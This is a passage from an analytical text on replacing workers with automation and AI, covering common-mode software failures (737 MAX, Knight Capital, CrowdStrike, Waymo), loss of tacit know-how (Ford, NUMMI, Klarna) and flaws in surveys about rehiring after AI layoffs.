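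Whether a supervisor can take over also depends on how quickly the fault develops. Bainbridge thought that operators could handle a fault manually if the process could wait several minutes while they worked out what was happening. When faults develop within a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, a supervisor can't help and the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

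## Design faults that repeat across every machine

Machines of the same model run the same program, so a mistake by its designers is a latent failure in all of them from the day they are installed, even though a supervisor usually deals with one faulty machine at a time. Replacing a workforce with machines can therefore exchange many small errors, made by different people on different days, for one large error that a few engineers made months earlier.

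Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault makes many units fail at once or in the same way. If every robot forklift in a warehouse misreads a new type of pallet label, each will fail the first time it encounters one. Employees can share a fault too, for example when a trainer teaches a whole team the wrong procedure, but they differ in experience and habits, so some of them will probably notice the mistake.

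### A thousand clerks and one program

Suppose an office employs 1,000 clerks who each handle 100 cases a day and get 1% of them wrong. Together they make about 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases. If each error is independent of the others, the standard deviation of the daily total is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{100{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 31$$

so almost every day brings between 900 and 1,100 errors.

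The office then replaces the clerks with a program that has a 1% chance each day of spoiling all 100,000 cases and otherwise makes no errors. The average is still 1,000 errors a day, but the standard deviation is now $100{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 9,950. Over 250 working days, the chance that the program spoils every case on at least one day is $1 - 0.99^{250}$, or 92%.

Although the average number of errors is the same, the office can cope with the clerks' errors far more easily than the program's. Suppose a team can correct 1,500 cases a day. It clears the clerks' errors by the evening. After the program ruins a day's cases, the team needs 67 working days to correct them, and the average customer waits nearly seven weeks. If the cases are benefit payments, some people will be unable to pay their rent in that time, and the delays will attract lawyers and journalists.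 Each error does more harm when many occur at once, so the program has a higher expected loss even though it makes no more errors on average. A single failure could also threaten the office's survival.

Making the program more reliable helps less than one might expect. With a 0.1% chance of error each day, it makes 90% fewer errors than the clerks, but the office still has a 22% chance of at least one ruined day within a year.

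The example exaggerates the contrast, because real clerks do not err independently. They use the same forms and follow the same instructions. If the errors in any two cases have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sigma = \sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}$$

If 100,000 cases each have a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 31. A correlation of only 0.01 between errors in any two cases raises it to about 995. Programs seldom get every case wrong, since most faults affect only one type of case. An office comparing programs with workers should therefore ask how many cases a single fault can affect before someone stops it.

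### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Stopping a fault takes time, and some systems leave very little. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this point in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at Three Mile Island. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A clerk's out-tray provides slack, because a wrong letter may lie there until Monday and a colleague can take it out. A program that sends each letter as soon as it has written it leaves no time for anyone to do this.

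Perrow worried most about tightly coupled systems that are also complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow claimed that serious accidents in such systems are unavoidable, even if rare. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and strict obedience, and he thought no organisation could provide both. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. He concluded that societies should give up nuclear power.

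Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disagreed with Perrow. In the 1980s they studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, all of which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, officers normally gave the orders, but when aircraft were landing in quick succession, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small slips as warnings. The carriers combined central control with improvisation, which Perrow had considered impossible.

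The dispute is hard to settle. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good safety records, but an organisation can go years without a disaster and still run a small risk of one. Perrow's claim is hard to refute because a defender can attribute any safe record to luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better, although no weapon ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

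Automation can weaken the defences that the Berkeley group described, because they depend on many experienced people with overlapping duties, and these are the people a machine replaces. If the machine also works faster, coupling becomes tighter. Employers can avoid some of this by restoring slack, for example by holding payments overnight before sending them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and again after the pilots corrected it.

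This happened to a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, but they switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. In December the American aviation regulator, the FAA, estimated that without a correction the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the House of Representatives. The FAA had told crews how to respond, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

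Regulators around the world then grounded the entire fleet of nearly 400 aircraft, and the FAA did not lift its ban until November 2020. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. After a pilot's mistake, an airline can retrain that pilot and keep its other aircraft flying, but these aircraft all shared the same design, so airlines could not separate safe ones from unsafe ones.

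The two crashes were more than four months apart because each required a faulty sensor as well as the faulty design. In a common-mode failure of this kind, the first crash gives some warning of later ones. The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes suggests that it had enough information to ground the fleet after the first crash.

### Knight Capital

Software that trades shares can do damage much faster. Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator, describes Knight's collapse in 2012. The company's program for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody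 tested the function afterwards.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace the old function and gave it the same software switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and no colleague checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch started the new code on seven servers and the old function on the eighth. Without its counter, the old function kept sending orders that exchanges had already filled.

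The program made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. A trader entering one order by hand every ten seconds would have entered 270 in that time. Knight lost more than $460 million, ran short of capital and merged with another firm within a year. It also paid $12 million to settle charges brought by the SEC (2013). This was a crisis by Pearson and Clair's definition, and it began with one technician's ordinary mistake.

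Knight had several chances to limit the loss. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that identified the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the program. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another program mistakenly used test data in live trading, and it had corrected only that program. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

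### CrowdStrike

Knight's fault mainly hurt Knight, but on 19 July 2024 a fault at the American security company CrowdStrike caused failures at thousands of other organisations. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and the company frequently sends it files that describe new threats. According to the company's analysis, published that August, one kind of file used 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted any value in the last field, so the mismatch had done no harm in tests or in use. The file sent on 19 July required a specific value there, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

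CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. Computers at unrelated organisations failed on the same morning because they ran the same security software.

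These cases show how a shared fault can cause a crisis, but not how often this happens, because nobody writes official reports on the thousands of updates that work. Estimating whether shared software does more good than harm requires a record of every failure in a large fleet of machines and a comparable group of people doing the same work.

### Driverless cars as a counter-example

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses the same automated driving system across its fleet, so a design fault could affect thousands of cars. Waymo analysed 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. It estimated that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the estimated reduction was 95%, with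 about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58.

The human figure includes an adjustment for the injury crashes that people do not report to the police, about 32% of the total. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and Waymo did not adjust those figures, so the adjustment explains little of the result.

Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They had 68% fewer crashes overall, counting all those a person would normally report. That figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes, and the results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

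In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) interviewed several critics who doubt that the comparison is fair. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo had driven mostly on slow city streets and controlled which data it released. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, which partly answers the objection about slow streets, but the 82% figure therefore doesn't cover freeway driving. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, so fewer people are there to be hurt. This probably explains some of the fall in injuries, but it cannot explain the fall in airbag deployments, since airbags go off in empty cars too.

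Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, noted that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, while Americans average one death per 80 million miles or so. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have a 47% chance of two or more fatal crashes in 127 million miles. The comparison also disadvantages Waymo by counting a multi-vehicle crash entirely against the one Waymo car. Koopman estimates that a clear answer on deaths will take about 2 billion miles.

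Koopman's more serious objection is that a software update could make the whole fleet more dangerous overnight. He suggests that companies restart their count of safe miles after each major update. Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool different versions of a safety technology, and that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both are right, so a good average safety record across past versions cannot rule out a dangerous update.

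Waymo's fleet has already had common-mode failures. A power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they may go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but so many cars asked for help at once that replies came late and some cars stood still in the road. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car separately. The remote staff could cope with scattered requests, much as the correction team in the office example can cope with scattered errors.

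On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered the same closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. No collisions or injuries resulted, but California barred the company from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had to withdraw every car from the freeway because any of them might make the same mistake, whereas a human driver who ignores the cones may lose a licence while other drivers carry on.

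Waymo's record therefore shows both removal and shift. Injuries on city streets have fallen sharply, and the count includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, so Waymo has not simply moved the injuries to them. A faulty update would have to cause 841 additional injury crashes to cancel the benefit, or about one for every five cars in the fleet of 4,488 that Waymo recalled in November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This is conceivable, but Waymo or a regulator would very likely stop the fleet long before then.

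For the operator, however, the risk has changed from scattered crashes to a sudden loss of service. Alphabet can afford to suspend freeway rides, but a taxi firm with no other income might not survive a ban on all its cars. Even General Motors closed Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary, the year after a single notorious crash.

### Staged roll-out, diversity and manual fallback

The simplest way to limit a shared fault is to release new software in stages. In the office example, suppose every ruined day results from a faulty update, and engineers first try each update on 1% of cases. If they notice the fault before extending the update to the rest, it spoils 1,000 cases instead of 100,000, and the correction team can clear them within a day. CrowdStrike's customers could already test new versions of its main program on a few computers, but the threat files went to everyone at once. The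 company has since begun to release the threat files in stages too.

Staging works only if the fault appears during the trial and someone is looking for it. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but nothing went wrong until the first orders used the switch. A fault can also stay hidden for months. On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email and office services failed for about 24 hours because of a Windows defect the company had introduced in July, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares ‘Code Red’ After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026). A trial lasting a few weeks would presumably have missed it. One executive told colleagues that the component had gone through about ten years of "acceptable failures", the small warnings that a high-reliability organisation would investigate.

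Diversity means using different systems for the same work, so that one fault cannot affect all of it. If the office divides its cases equally between two unrelated programs, each with a 1% daily chance of failing, the chance of losing a whole day's cases at least once in the year falls from 92% to about 2.5%. But the office will almost certainly lose half a day's cases at least once, and it has to pay for two programs and keep both up to date.

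Unrelated programs may fail together more often than this calculation assumes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write programs to the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. In 1,255 cases at least two programs failed, far more than independent errors would produce. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Accidental diversity can also cause failures. Knight Capital's crisis began because one of its eight servers ran different code from the rest and nobody knew it.

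Manual fallback means keeping enough people to do the most urgent work without the machine. An office that retains 100 of its 1,000 clerks can still process a tenth of its cases, if they have kept in practice and someone can tell which cases are urgent. *Microsoft Says Services Fully Restored After Outage Roiled World* (Day, Anderson and Constantz, 2026) reports that office workers turned to telephones and paper during the Microsoft outage, and that Britain's National Health Service rescheduled some procedures. The fallback kept many organisations going, but at a cost. The range in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) covers insured losses alone. Customers bore much of the loss, while Microsoft's share price hardly moved.

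Employers who plan for one machine failing at a time are likely to keep too few workers in reserve. Ten spare drivers are plenty for a warehouse whose 100 robot forklifts break down separately, but they can do little when all 100 stop at once. A cheaper safeguard is an automatic stop that does not depend on the faulty program. If Knight Capital's trading had stopped after five minutes, the firm would have lost about $50 million at its average rate of loss, instead of $460 million, and might have remained independent.

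### Repairing every machine at once

Shared software is also easier to correct than a workforce, because engineers can fix a fault once and send the fix to every machine. If 1,000 clerks misunderstand a rule, the office has to retrain all of them, some will forget, and new recruits may make the same mistake. Identical errors are also easier to undo. After a bad day, the office in the example might write a script that corrects all 100,000 cases in an hour, whereas someone has to find the clerks' 1,000 errors one by one. If that were always possible, the program could be a much better choice than the clerks despite its occasional bad days.

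Some real repairs have worked roughly like this. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and can push the nose down only once each time they show too steep an angle. The FAA required the change on every 737 MAX before it flew again. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo announced an update for its whole fleet, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Over many years, such permanent repairs could make a fleet far more reliable than any succession of human drivers, who must each learn from the beginning.

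But a repair cannot undo some kinds of harm. Boeing's came after 346 people had died, and Knight could not take back its trades. A repair may also fail to reach the machines. CrowdStrike had a correct file ready within 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download it, so technicians had to restart them one at a time and delete the faulty file by hand. A hurried repair can also spread the fault. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on the old function there as well.

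Fast repair also conflicts with staged release. Claims Journal reports that a Microsoft executive, in a memo about a separate incident, complained that an urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach all systems, and wanted the most urgent security fixes to take an hour. A company that changes every machine within an hour has very little time to notice that the change is faulty. It could reserve fast release for restoring an earlier, proven version, but that would not help against a new attack or a fault that was there from the start.

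Engineers also have to understand a fault before they can correct it, which may be difficult when a program has learned its behaviour from data. Waymo updated its cars in late 2025 to stop them passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the recorded violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The road-safety regulator is now investigating whether the repair failed. Waymo also recalled its cars in June 2026 for driving into closed freeway lanes, five months before the incident at Burlingame. When it recalled them again for the same problem in November, it had no new software ready, and the only remedy it could apply to every car at once was to keep them off the freeway.

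## Know-how lost when experienced staff leave

Experienced staff routinely correct for unrecorded faults in materials, designs and procedures. If they leave before anyone learns what they were correcting, the faults remain and later cause defects, recalls or bad service. Engineers can send a repair to every machine overnight, but only after someone has worked out what is wrong, and the employees whom the machines replaced are often best placed to do that. Losing their knowledge is different from deskilling, in which people keep their jobs but lose skills they no longer practise.

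### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A fitter in a car plant may feel that a bolt is about to strip its thread but be unable to describe the feeling to a trainee. The same fitter may know that one supplier's door seals stiffen in cold weather. That fact is not tacit, because the fitter could write it down, but the plant still loses it if nobody asks before the fitter leaves. An exit interview can record the fact about the seals, but a trainee needs months of work beside the fitter to develop the feel for the bolt.

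Suppose the plant builds 200 cars a day and one car in 50 has a seal too stiff for the door to close properly. The fitter notices and moves the hinge by a millimetre. The fitter does this four times a day, or 1,000 times in a year of 250 working days, and none of these adjustments appear in the defect records. A robot then takes over and hangs every door exactly as the drawing specifies, so four cars a day leak. If the first owners complain after six months, the plant has already built 500 leaking cars. The stiff seals were a latent failure that the fitter's adjustments had kept from causing leaks.

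An American nuclear weapons programme lost know-how in this way, although no robots were involved. The government made a material code-named Fogbank for warheads in the 1980s and needed more of it in the 2000s. By then almost all of the experts had retired or left, and they had kept few records of the process, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. The programme fell behind schedule while engineers worked out how to make the material again.

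Machine learning should, in principle, reduce the problem. A program that learns from examples does not need anyone to state a rule, so it might learn to recognise a stiff seal from pictures or force readings, much as the fitter did. But somebody has to record the right examples. If the plant has only drawings and a defect log, a program trained on them cannot learn the fitter's adjustments, because neither records them.

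### General Motors, NUMMI and Tesla

General Motors spent heavily on automation in the 1980s, under its chairman Roger Smith, as one remedy for unreliable work. The best-known disappointment of this effort was the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. Press reports from the time describe robots that painted each other instead of the cars, and a line that stopped for hours while technicians looked for the fault.

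The other remedy was a joint venture with Toyota, which in 1984 reopened a plant in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. Toyota managed the new company, New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), and hired most of its workers from the old plant. The management researcher Paul Adler reported in 1993 that absenteeism was 3% to 4% at NUMMI, compared with 20% to 25% under GM. Workers could pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. Teams also recorded some of what they knew by writing the instructions for their own jobs and revising them when someone found a better way.

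James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared NUMMI with two other plants in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990).

| Plant | Assembly hours per car | Assembly defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| GM, Framingham (1986) | 31 | about 130 |
| NUMMI, Fremont (1987) | 19 | 45 |
| Toyota, Takaoka (1986) | 16 | 45 |

Framingham was an ordinary GM plant with no showcase robots, so these figures compare ways of managing people rather than people with robots. NUMMI also benefited from Toyota's car designs and from workers who had good reason to turn up, having just spent up to two years without their old jobs. Even so, NUMMI cut absence and defects with largely the same people, so an employer who plans to automate to reduce these problems should at least consider whether better management would do it.

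NUMMI closed in 2010, and Tesla bought the plant. Tesla planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week there by the end of 2017, but was making only about 2,000 a week at the end of March 2018. In April its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that people were underrated. The company tore out a complicated network of conveyor belts and set up an extra, much less automated assembly line in a tent. It built 5,000 Model 3s in the last week of June.

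Musk's favourite example was a robot that placed glass-fibre mats on top of battery packs. It kept failing to pick up the fluffy material, which human hands manage easily. Engineers then tested the car without the mats, found no difference in the noise inside, and dropped them. Nobody had built the Model 3 by hand before, so Tesla had not lost any experienced worker's knowledge. The case is good evidence that some tasks are hard to automate, but much weaker evidence about the know-how lost when staff leave.

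### Robots and the quality of exports

Stories about failed factories don't show how robots usually affect quality. DeStefano and Timmis (2021), in *Robots and Export Quality*, looked for an average effect across 59 countries, 16 manufacturing industries and 5,646 products between 2000 and 2015. They expected robots to improve quality because a machine repeats a weld or a cut with less variation than a person. Even a cutting robot of the 1980s worked to within a millimetre.

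No database records defects for so many products, so they inferred quality from American import statistics. If two countries charge the same price for the same kind of product and Americans buy more from one of them, its version is presumably better. In formal terms, the quality $q$ of a country's version of a product is

$$\ln q = \frac{\ln x + \sigma \ln p - a}{\sigma - 1}$$

where $x$ is the quantity Americans import, $p$ is the price, and $a$ adjusts for the product and the year. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how readily buyers switch to another country's version when prices change. With $\sigma = 3$, a country that sells twice as much as another at the same price gets a quality score about 41% higher.

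Industries that already make good products may also buy more robots, so the researchers used an instrument, as the injury studies did. They predicted an industry's robots from those of its foreign customers in other parts of the world, based on who bought its exports in 2000. If a Thai industry sold mainly to Germany then, for example, the spread of robots in the same German industry predicts their spread in the Thai one. A 10% rise in robots among customers went with a 7% rise among suppliers.

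With this method, 10% more robots raised export quality by 1.2%. The effect was 2.7% in developing countries and only 0.4% in developed ones, where it was barely distinguishable from zero. Doubling the number of robots would therefore raise quality by about 20% in developing countries and 3% in developed ones. In both groups, the products that started out worst improved most, and developing countries had more of them, which helps to explain the difference. Rich countries had also installed many of their robots before 2000, and may have had most of the benefit by then. The journal version, *Robots and export quality* (DeStefano and Timmis, 2024), reached the same overall conclusion.

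With this instrument, as with the one in the injury studies, the estimated effect of robots includes the effect of any other improvement that arrives with them, such as the production standards that multinational customers often impose on their suppliers. The quality score also reflects anything else that makes Americans buy more at a given price, such as a well-known brand or reliable delivery.

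The estimates also hold the number of workers in each industry constant, so they come closer to showing the effect of adding robots to a workforce of a given size than the effect of replacing workers with robots. An industry could gain from precise welding and still lose something when its best fitters leave. On average, though, robots appear to improve products, so anyone who predicts that automation will lower quality at a particular plant has to explain why that plant should be an exception.

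### Ford's 350 engineers

Ford looked like such an exception in June 2026. Charles Poon, its vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had mistakenly expected that giving its design requirements to an AI system would produce a high-quality product. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company had taken on 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from suppliers. Known internally as "gray beards", they train junior staff, rework AI tools that had performed badly, and hold compulsory weekly reviews to look for weak points in a design before it reaches the factory.

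Poon's explanation fits the idea of tacit knowledge, because design requirements are the part of engineering that people have already written down. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that experienced people had left before passing their knowledge on to the systems, which then amplified weak inputs instead of catching flaws.

Ford's statement, reproduced in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, describes more than 350 specialists added "through internal promotions or new talent". Those promoted internally had never left, and Ford has not published how many of the 350 were returning. Many headlines nevertheless said that Ford was rehiring engineers whom AI had replaced. Poon was vague about why the veterans had gone, and although Ford has cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, this does not show that AI took over the work of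 the people who left.

Ford still uses automatic inspection. It credits part of its improvement to an AI system that uses more than 1,000 cameras (900, according to Rosenholtz) in 33 plants to check hoses, electrical connections and other parts. When the system finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who corrects it before the part moves on. The cameras can catch a hose that somebody forgot to connect, but they would not flag one that runs too close to the exhaust if every car matched the drawing. A veteran may notice that problem in a design review.

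Ford rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 Initial Quality Study by the market researcher J.D. Power. Owners reported 152 problems per 100 Fords. The engineers and the cameras could each have contributed, but Ford made other changes too. It put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one manager in 2023, formed a 40-person team to check software and added more than 100,000 automated tests. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change helped.

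The study covers only the first 90 days of ownership, and Ford's record on recalls is much worse. By late June it had issued 51 recalls in 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles, over twice as many as any other carmaker. Many of those vehicles are older, so the recalls mostly reflect earlier designs rather than the engineers' recent work. It will therefore take several years to find out whether cars designed under their supervision need fewer recalls.

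### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In services, experienced staff who leave take their understanding of customers with them. An experienced agent may recognise from two sentences that a caller asking about a late fee is really worried about losing their home. A chatbot that answers only the question about the fee has followed its instructions but has not addressed the caller's worry.

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the usual example of a firm that replaced customer service staff with AI and regretted it. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and could do the work of 700 representatives. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again and promised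 customers that they could always reach a human.

The change was smaller than it sounded. CX Dive reported at the time that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, and that Klarna said repeat problems had fallen 25% since its launch. That is the company's own figure, and the fall could also reflect customers who gave up. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still "AI-first" and, apart from freelance customer-service agents, was not replacing employees who left. By early 2026 Klarna said the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, an investment research note from Sacra. In the autumn the company spoke of hiring a "small number" of skilled people for complex and sensitive cases.

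Klarna's replacement has lasted more than two years for routine questions. Its choice of new recruits also suggests that lost know-how was not the main problem, because it wanted students, professionals and entrepreneurs to work from home rather than veterans of its old call centres. Klarna seems to have missed human judgement and sympathy in difficult cases more than knowledge that particular employees had taken with them.

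In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls, but it reversed the decision within weeks. The 45 jobs were half of the 90 it was cutting at the time, according to the Cootamundra Herald. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to HR Leader, citing the Australian Financial Review. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national labour tribunal, ITPro reports.

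On 21 August the bank reversed its decision. In a statement to Information Age, it admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and apologised to the staff, who could stay, move to another job in the bank or take redundancy. The bank did not blame the bot in the statement. If the union's account is right, the bank overestimated how many calls the bot would save and ran short of people, which would have happened even if every agent had been a novice. The 45 jobs were under 2% of a contact-centre staff of about 2,400, so the reversal shows very little about whether a bank could automate most of its calls.

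### What the rehiring surveys measure

Surveys appear to show such reversals are common. In October 2026 SHL, a company that sells tests for assessing employees, published research on "AI rebounding", in which an employer replaces someone with AI and then asks them to return. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, reports that 19.1% of American respondents said this had happened to them. That is a share of everyone who answered, but the article's headline presents it as nearly 20% of workers replaced by AI. If a firm with 1,000 employees replaces 50 and asks 10 of them back, that is 20% of those replaced but 1% of the workforce.

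The research firm Propeller Insights ran the survey online for SHL in June and July. *AI Rebounding* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the sample as 2,036 employed adults, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in Britain, where the figure was 13%. Respondents reported their own experience, and nobody checked with their employers why the jobs had gone. The question was also about being invited back, so some of these people may never have returned.

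Taken literally, the American figure is not credible. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, and 19.1% of them is about 30 million. Employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts from January to October 2026 and in 54,836 in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Thirty million is about 170 times the two totals combined. Challenger's count surely misses many cuts, because employers do not always announce them or admit that AI was the reason, but it is hard to believe it misses more than 99%.

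Chance cannot explain the gap either. In a random sample of 1,029 people, the margin of error on 19.1% is about 2.4 percentage points. More likely, some people read the question loosely, for instance as covering a change of duties, or clicked through without reading it. Online surveys often rely on people who sign up to answer questionnaires for small rewards, and such panels can greatly overstate how common rare experiences are. When the Pew Research Center asked members of one such panel in 2022 whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of adults under 30 said yes. The rate in SHL's survey was also high in the youngest group, at 24% among those aged 18 to 24.

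No survey of this design could show how often employers regret replacing people. Propeller interviewed only people with jobs, so it missed anyone whom AI had replaced and was still out of work. SHL's results are more useful on what workers would want before returning. About half wanted a substantial pay rise, and 42% wanted guarantees about job security. They may get neither, since the research firm Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs, with the jobs going offshore or coming back at lower pay (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*).

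Surveys of employers have a better denominator, but their results differ. In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated jobs because of AI said they had later reinstated the same or similar roles. The outplacement firm Careerminds found that 32.7% of organisations with AI-led layoffs had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles, and another 35.6% for more than half (Tilo, 2026, *AI rebounding will cost more*). Together these groups make up 68%, more than double Robert Half's figure for organisations that had reinstated any roles at all.

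Robert Half also asked managers who had reinstated roles why they had done so, and 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace. They make up about 13% of all the managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI. Almost as many of those who reinstated roles, 39%, named growing demand, which can lead a firm to hire again even when the AI works as planned. Lost know-how therefore seems to be a real reason for regretting the cuts, but only for a minority of managers. Robert Half is a recruitment firm with a commercial interest in reporting a need to hire, which may have influenced the results.

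Some employers report lasting success. People Matters describes a survey of human-resources leaders in which 21.4% said automation had fully replaced roles without operational problems, while 66.1% said it had replaced only some tasks. Full replacement is also less common than the publicity suggests. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which only 20% of 321 customer-service leaders had reduced their staff while adopting AI. Gartner's widely quoted figure that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the people AI replaced is a forecast, published with a planning method meant to help employers avoid the problem.

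### Why failures are easier to find

The press is more likely to report on a bank that cuts 45 jobs and has to apologise than on one that makes the same cuts and answers its calls just as well. The successful bank also has little reason to invite journalists in. Suppose 100 employers replace staff with AI and 20 of them fail. If the press reports half of the failures and one in 40 of the successes, readers see ten stories of failure and two of success. They would conclude that five in six replacements fail, when the true figure is one in five.

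Employers' publicity creates the opposite bias. They tend to announce a replacement at the start, when it looks promising and nobody can know whether it will last. Klarna, for example, published its figures after one month. Employers have less reason to announce a reversal. Gartner has predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that cut customer-service staff because of AI will refill the jobs under new titles. A researcher who searched for the old titles would miss this hiring.

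For a fair count, researchers would have to start with every employer that replaced staff with robots in a given year, including those nobody wrote about. They would have to record defects, complaints and staff numbers before the change and for several years after it. In the car door example, researchers who stopped after three months would have found no complaints and counted the robot as a success.

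## Misconduct and responsibility when a machine does the work

Some of the workers a machine replaces would have stolen, cheated or harassed a colleague, so an employer may expect misconduct crises to end when they leave, as sick days do. Whether that happens depends on three separate claims: machines do not steal or harass, people may behave worse when they act through a machine, and someone still has to answer for the result. These can all be true, in which case replacement would remove some misconduct and shift the rest to customers, managers and suppliers.

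### From dishonest cashiers to dishonest customers

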